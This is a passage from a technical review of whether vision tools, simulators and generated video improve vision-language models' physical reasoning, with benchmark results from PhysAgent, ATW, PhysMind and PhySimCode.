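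All the questions should use the same yes/no format, so that a model doesn't fail merely because it gives two numbers instead of one. The researchers should also repeat the test after training the model on a few examples from the new scene. If it learns much faster than a model without the earlier training, that training had taught it something general about balance that it could not yet apply.

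## Do specialist vision tools and simulators close the gap?

Another way to find out what a VLM lacks is to give it outside help and see which errors disappear. If poor perception is the problem, tools that measure depth or track objects should raise its scores. If the model can't compute outcomes, those tools should help little and a simulator should help a lot. Many aids supply several kinds of help at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

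### PhysAgent

PhysAgent, the remedy that Chow and colleagues propose in *PhysBench*, works in three steps:

1. A person or the VLM sorts the question by type, and the system adds stored physical knowledge to the prompt. For a question about light, it adds the rule that a shadow moves in the opposite direction to the light source.
2. Three vision models examine the picture. Grounding DINO finds objects, SAM outlines them, and Depth Anything estimates how far away each point is. The system can also look up an object's properties, such as the elasticity of a football.
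3. The VLM reasons step by step from this material and checks its conclusion before it answers.

GPT-4o's overall score rose by 18.4% in relative terms with PhysAgent, or about 9 percentage points. Because PhysAgent includes step-by-step reasoning, the table also shows results for that reasoning alone.

| Domain | GPT-4o | With step-by-step reasoning | With PhysAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relationships | 64.8% | 70.5% | 84.2% |
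| Scene understanding | 30.1% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Object properties | 56.9% | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Dynamics | 46.9% | 47.7% | 51.3% |

The largest gain is on questions about relationships, such as which object is closest to the camera or how far apart two objects are. A depth map alone nearly gives the answer to the first, so GPT-4o had probably been judging distances badly.

Dynamics gained only 4.4 points. The contrast is sharper for Phi-3V, which gained 9.1 points on relationships and 0.2 on dynamics. Outlines and depth maps describe each frame, but predicting which can a ball will land in requires knowing how it moves between frames and after the last one. None of the three vision models predicts motion, and a stored rule that thrown balls fall isn't enough to work out where this one will land. The small gain is therefore consistent with either coarse measurement of motion or a failure to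 compute the outcome.

PhysAgent also can't show whether missing knowledge or poor perception caused the original errors, because the main experiments add the stored knowledge and the vision tools together. On a question about light, GPT-4o may have lacked the rule about shadows, or it may have had the rule but mislocated the shadow. Stored facts about mass and elasticity should help most with object properties, yet PhysAgent did no better there than step-by-step reasoning, which is weak evidence against missing knowledge. Running the system with only the stored knowledge, then with only the vision tools, would be a better test.

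### Robot tests with MOKA

Chow and colleagues also tested whether better physical understanding helps a robot. They used MOKA, a system in which a VLM marks where to grasp an object and where to move it, and software turns the marks into arm movements. GPT-4o controlled a simulated arm in five kinds of task. In the force task, the arm had to grasp fragile, soft and rigid objects, such as an egg, a plastic cup and an iron ball.

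| Share of attempts | MOKA | With PhysAgent | With fine-tuning on PhysBench data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force task: success | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Force task: reasoning error | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Force task: execution error | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of five tasks: success | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Average of five tasks: reasoning error | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The researchers counted reasoning and execution errors separately. In the force task, all of the improvement came from better reasoning, and execution errors stayed at 0.3. That improvement, from 0.2 to 0.5, could be due to chance, because the rates for single tasks come in steps of 0.1, which suggests about ten attempts each. The fall in reasoning errors across all five tasks is more convincing.

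These tasks require little prediction of motion, since knowing that an egg breaks easily is enough to choose a gentle grip. *SIMPACT* (2025) addresses prediction more directly by building a physics simulator from one colour-and-depth image, so a VLM can test an action before the robot performs it.

### Describing the scene in words

In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2024) tried to separate perception from reasoning. They trained a small VLM on simulated scenes to describe an image or video in physical terms, then gave a larger VLM that description along with the image or video and the question.

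On pictures of towers, the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy at judging stability from 59.6% to 85.1%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which started at 53.1% and 60.5%, also reached about 85%. Since all three ended up with similar scores, the descriptions probably largely determined the answers, and the larger models only had to read them off. On 20 photographs of real towers, GPT-4o improved from 55% to 70% and Gemini 1.5 Pro got slightly worse, but the sample is too small for either change to mean much.

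The results on CLEVRER's simulated collisions are more informative about reasoning. A description in ordinary prose raised GPT-4o's score on "what if" questions from 18.7% to 28.2%. When the description instead listed each object's position and speed frame by frame, GPT-4o scored only 19.2%. Either GPT-4o couldn't calculate with the numbers, or the numbers were wrong, since the small model had estimated them from eight frames. Balazadeh and colleagues left out questions about what happens next because their descriptions cover only events in the video.

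### Measuring motion or simulating it

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of help more clearly in *Asking the World*. Their system, ATW, builds a simulation of the scene in a video and runs it to answer questions. They tested Gemini 3 Flash with increasing amounts of help on 100 scenes each from CLEVRER and ContPhy.

| What Gemini 3 Flash could use | CLEVRER | ContPhy |
|---|---|---|
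| The video | 35.4% | 47.1% |
| Also object outlines, tracks and geometry | 42.1% | 51.4% |
| Also a simulation, built and run once | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| Also the chance to revise the simulation and run more tests | 82.3% | 68.0% |

On CLEVRER, tracking the objects added 7 points, and running a simulation added another 33. The gain from simulation was largest on the "what if" questions, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 9.7% with object tracking, about the same as guessing, and 70.8% with a simulation.

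*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier system from the same research group, reports a similar result. When the VLM could see the measured paths but not run the simulation, its score on "what if" questions fell from 71.9% to 16.2%, while its score on what happens next hardly changed (60.0% and 61.4%). A model can often predict the next event by extending a visible path. But if someone removes a ball from the scene, the others take paths that the video never showed, and the model has to compute them.

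This is some of the best evidence that a VLM can have good measurements and still fail to compute an outcome. But the simulation also supplies estimates of friction and mass that the tracks don't include, so the comparison doesn't test computation alone. The result also may not apply to stronger models. GPT-5.5, with eight frames and no tools, scored 85.7% on CLEVRER's prediction questions and 51.3% on its "what if" questions. On the full ContPhy test it scored 67.0%, not far behind the 70.6% that Gemini 3 Flash reached with all of ATW's help. Nobody has tested GPT-5.5 with the tracks alone.

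### What a simulator needs to know

Before a simulation can run, software has to estimate a long list of quantities from the video. Yang and colleagues need:

- each object's outline and identity in every frame
- the camera's properties and the distance to each visible point
- each object's three-dimensional shape, and its position and orientation over time
- the direction of gravity and the surfaces that support the objects
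- starting velocities, friction, the ratios between masses, and how strongly objects bounce off each other.

Visible motion reveals some of the hidden properties. Suppose a ball rolling at 1.0 m/s hits a resting ball head-on, and afterwards the first ball moves at 0.2 m/s and the second at 0.6 m/s. The first ball lost 0.8 m/s and the second gained 0.6 m/s, so the first has 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 times the mass of the second. The coefficient of restitution, which describes how bouncy the collision is, equals the speed at which the balls separate divided by the speed at which they approached:

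e = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1.0 − 0) = 0.4

If the tracking software measures the first ball's final speed as 0.3 m/s instead of 0.2, the mass ratio becomes 0.86 and the coefficient of restitution drops to 0.3. The simulation then carries these errors into every later collision.

Removing an object from a scene can make two others collide that never touched in the video, so the video can't show how they would bounce off each other. PhysMind then falls back on typical values and on objects that look similar, which means even a simulator needs some default assumptions.

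ATW estimates the hidden properties by simulating many combinations of values, keeping those that best match the video, and sampling new combinations near them. When Zeng and colleagues replaced this method with a random search that ran the same number of simulations, accuracy on CLEVRER fell from 83% to 43%. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with tracks and no simulation, so a badly fitted simulator may be no better than no simulator.

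#### Where errors remain

Yang and colleagues traced each of PhysMind's 117 wrong answers on 100 CLEVRER scenes to the earliest visible fault that could explain it.

| Earliest fault | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Outlines, shapes or positions | 31.6% |
| Fitting the observed motion, such as the timing of a collision | 28.2% |
| Small inaccuracies in the paths that grew over time | 19.7% |
| Objects that were barely visible | 12.8% |
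| Other | 7.7% |

Once a simulator does the calculation, most of the remaining errors come from measuring the scene. CLEVRER makes measurement easy because it uses simple shapes on a flat surface. Physion++ is harder because a system often has to infer friction, mass or bounciness from one short event, then apply that property after the objects have been rearranged behind a curtain. PhysMind scored 59.6% on the 384 Physion++ clips, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.5 and 50% for guessing. PhysMind answered both clips of a matched pair correctly 27.1% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

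Results on real videos are promising but come from small samples. ATW correctly answered 17 of 20 questions about removing a billiard ball, compared with 7 for GPT-5.5. On questions about what a toy car would do next, ATW got 12 of 20 right and GPT-5.5 got 10.

### Generated video as a simulation

A video generator can also act as a rough simulator, without needing estimates of mass or friction. In *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning*, Wang, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a generator to continue a video, then asked a VLM to answer the question from the generated video. For "what if" questions, an image model first edited the starting frames, for example by removing a stick from the path of a liquid. They compared this approach with step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) on ContPhy's liquid and bouncing-ball scenes.

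Simulation did better than reasoning on "what if" questions. For the liquids, it led by 10 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the VLM and by 17 with the small Qwen3-VL-4B. Reasoning did better on properties, by 27 points in one comparison with bouncing balls. This makes sense, since continuing a video doesn't reveal more about a ball's elasticity if the original motion has already shown it. Neither method was consistently better at predicting what happens next. A video generator isn't guaranteed to make liquid flow correctly, and simulation with Gemini 3 Pro still scored only 32% to 57% on the harder questions, predictions and "what if", including partial credit.

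Wang and colleagues then trained a small network to choose a method from the question and the first frame. For each training question, they ran both methods five times and set the target to

target = p(simulation) / (p(simulation) + p(reasoning))

where p is the share of correct answers. If simulation is right four times and reasoning once, the target is 0.8. The system simulates when the network's estimate exceeds 0.53, slightly more than half because simulation costs more. With Gemini 3 Pro, it simulated for 48% of the "what if" questions and 28% of the property questions, and its average accuracy was higher than with either method alone.

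Gemini 3 Pro could not decide for itself when to use simulation. When the researchers asked it whether a question required simulation, it almost always answered no. Similarly, many models on DominoBench failed to use the calculation that determined the answer until it was written out in a hint.

### Writing the simulation from scratch

ATW and PhysMind rely on specialist software for the measurements. *PhySimCode* (Kundu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models without that software, using 2,430 simulated videos of 162 physical phenomena. For each video, the model states the laws and values involved and writes a Python program that reproduces the video.

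Three AI judges gave the models between 4.3 and 4.9 out of 5 for stating correct physical laws, but only 1.5 to 2.5 for stating the laws at work in the video. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model at recovering values, got 7.7% of them to within 20%. Of its programs, 98.8% ran without errors, so programming was not the obstacle. It named just under half of the relevant quantities, and its estimates were close enough for only 18.5% of those it named.

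The low scores probably exaggerate the models' weakness, because a video may not reveal every value, such as the mass of a swinging pendulum. Kundu and colleagues report no score for people or specialist software on the same videos, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

They also tried four newer models on ten hard videos with 77 values in total. All the programs ran. Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 14 values and GPT-6 Astra only 4, although GPT-6 Astra's videos scored highest on one automatic measure of similarity to the originals. A program can evidently reproduce the look of an event with the wrong physical values, and it might then give wrong answers if someone removes an object or changes the friction.
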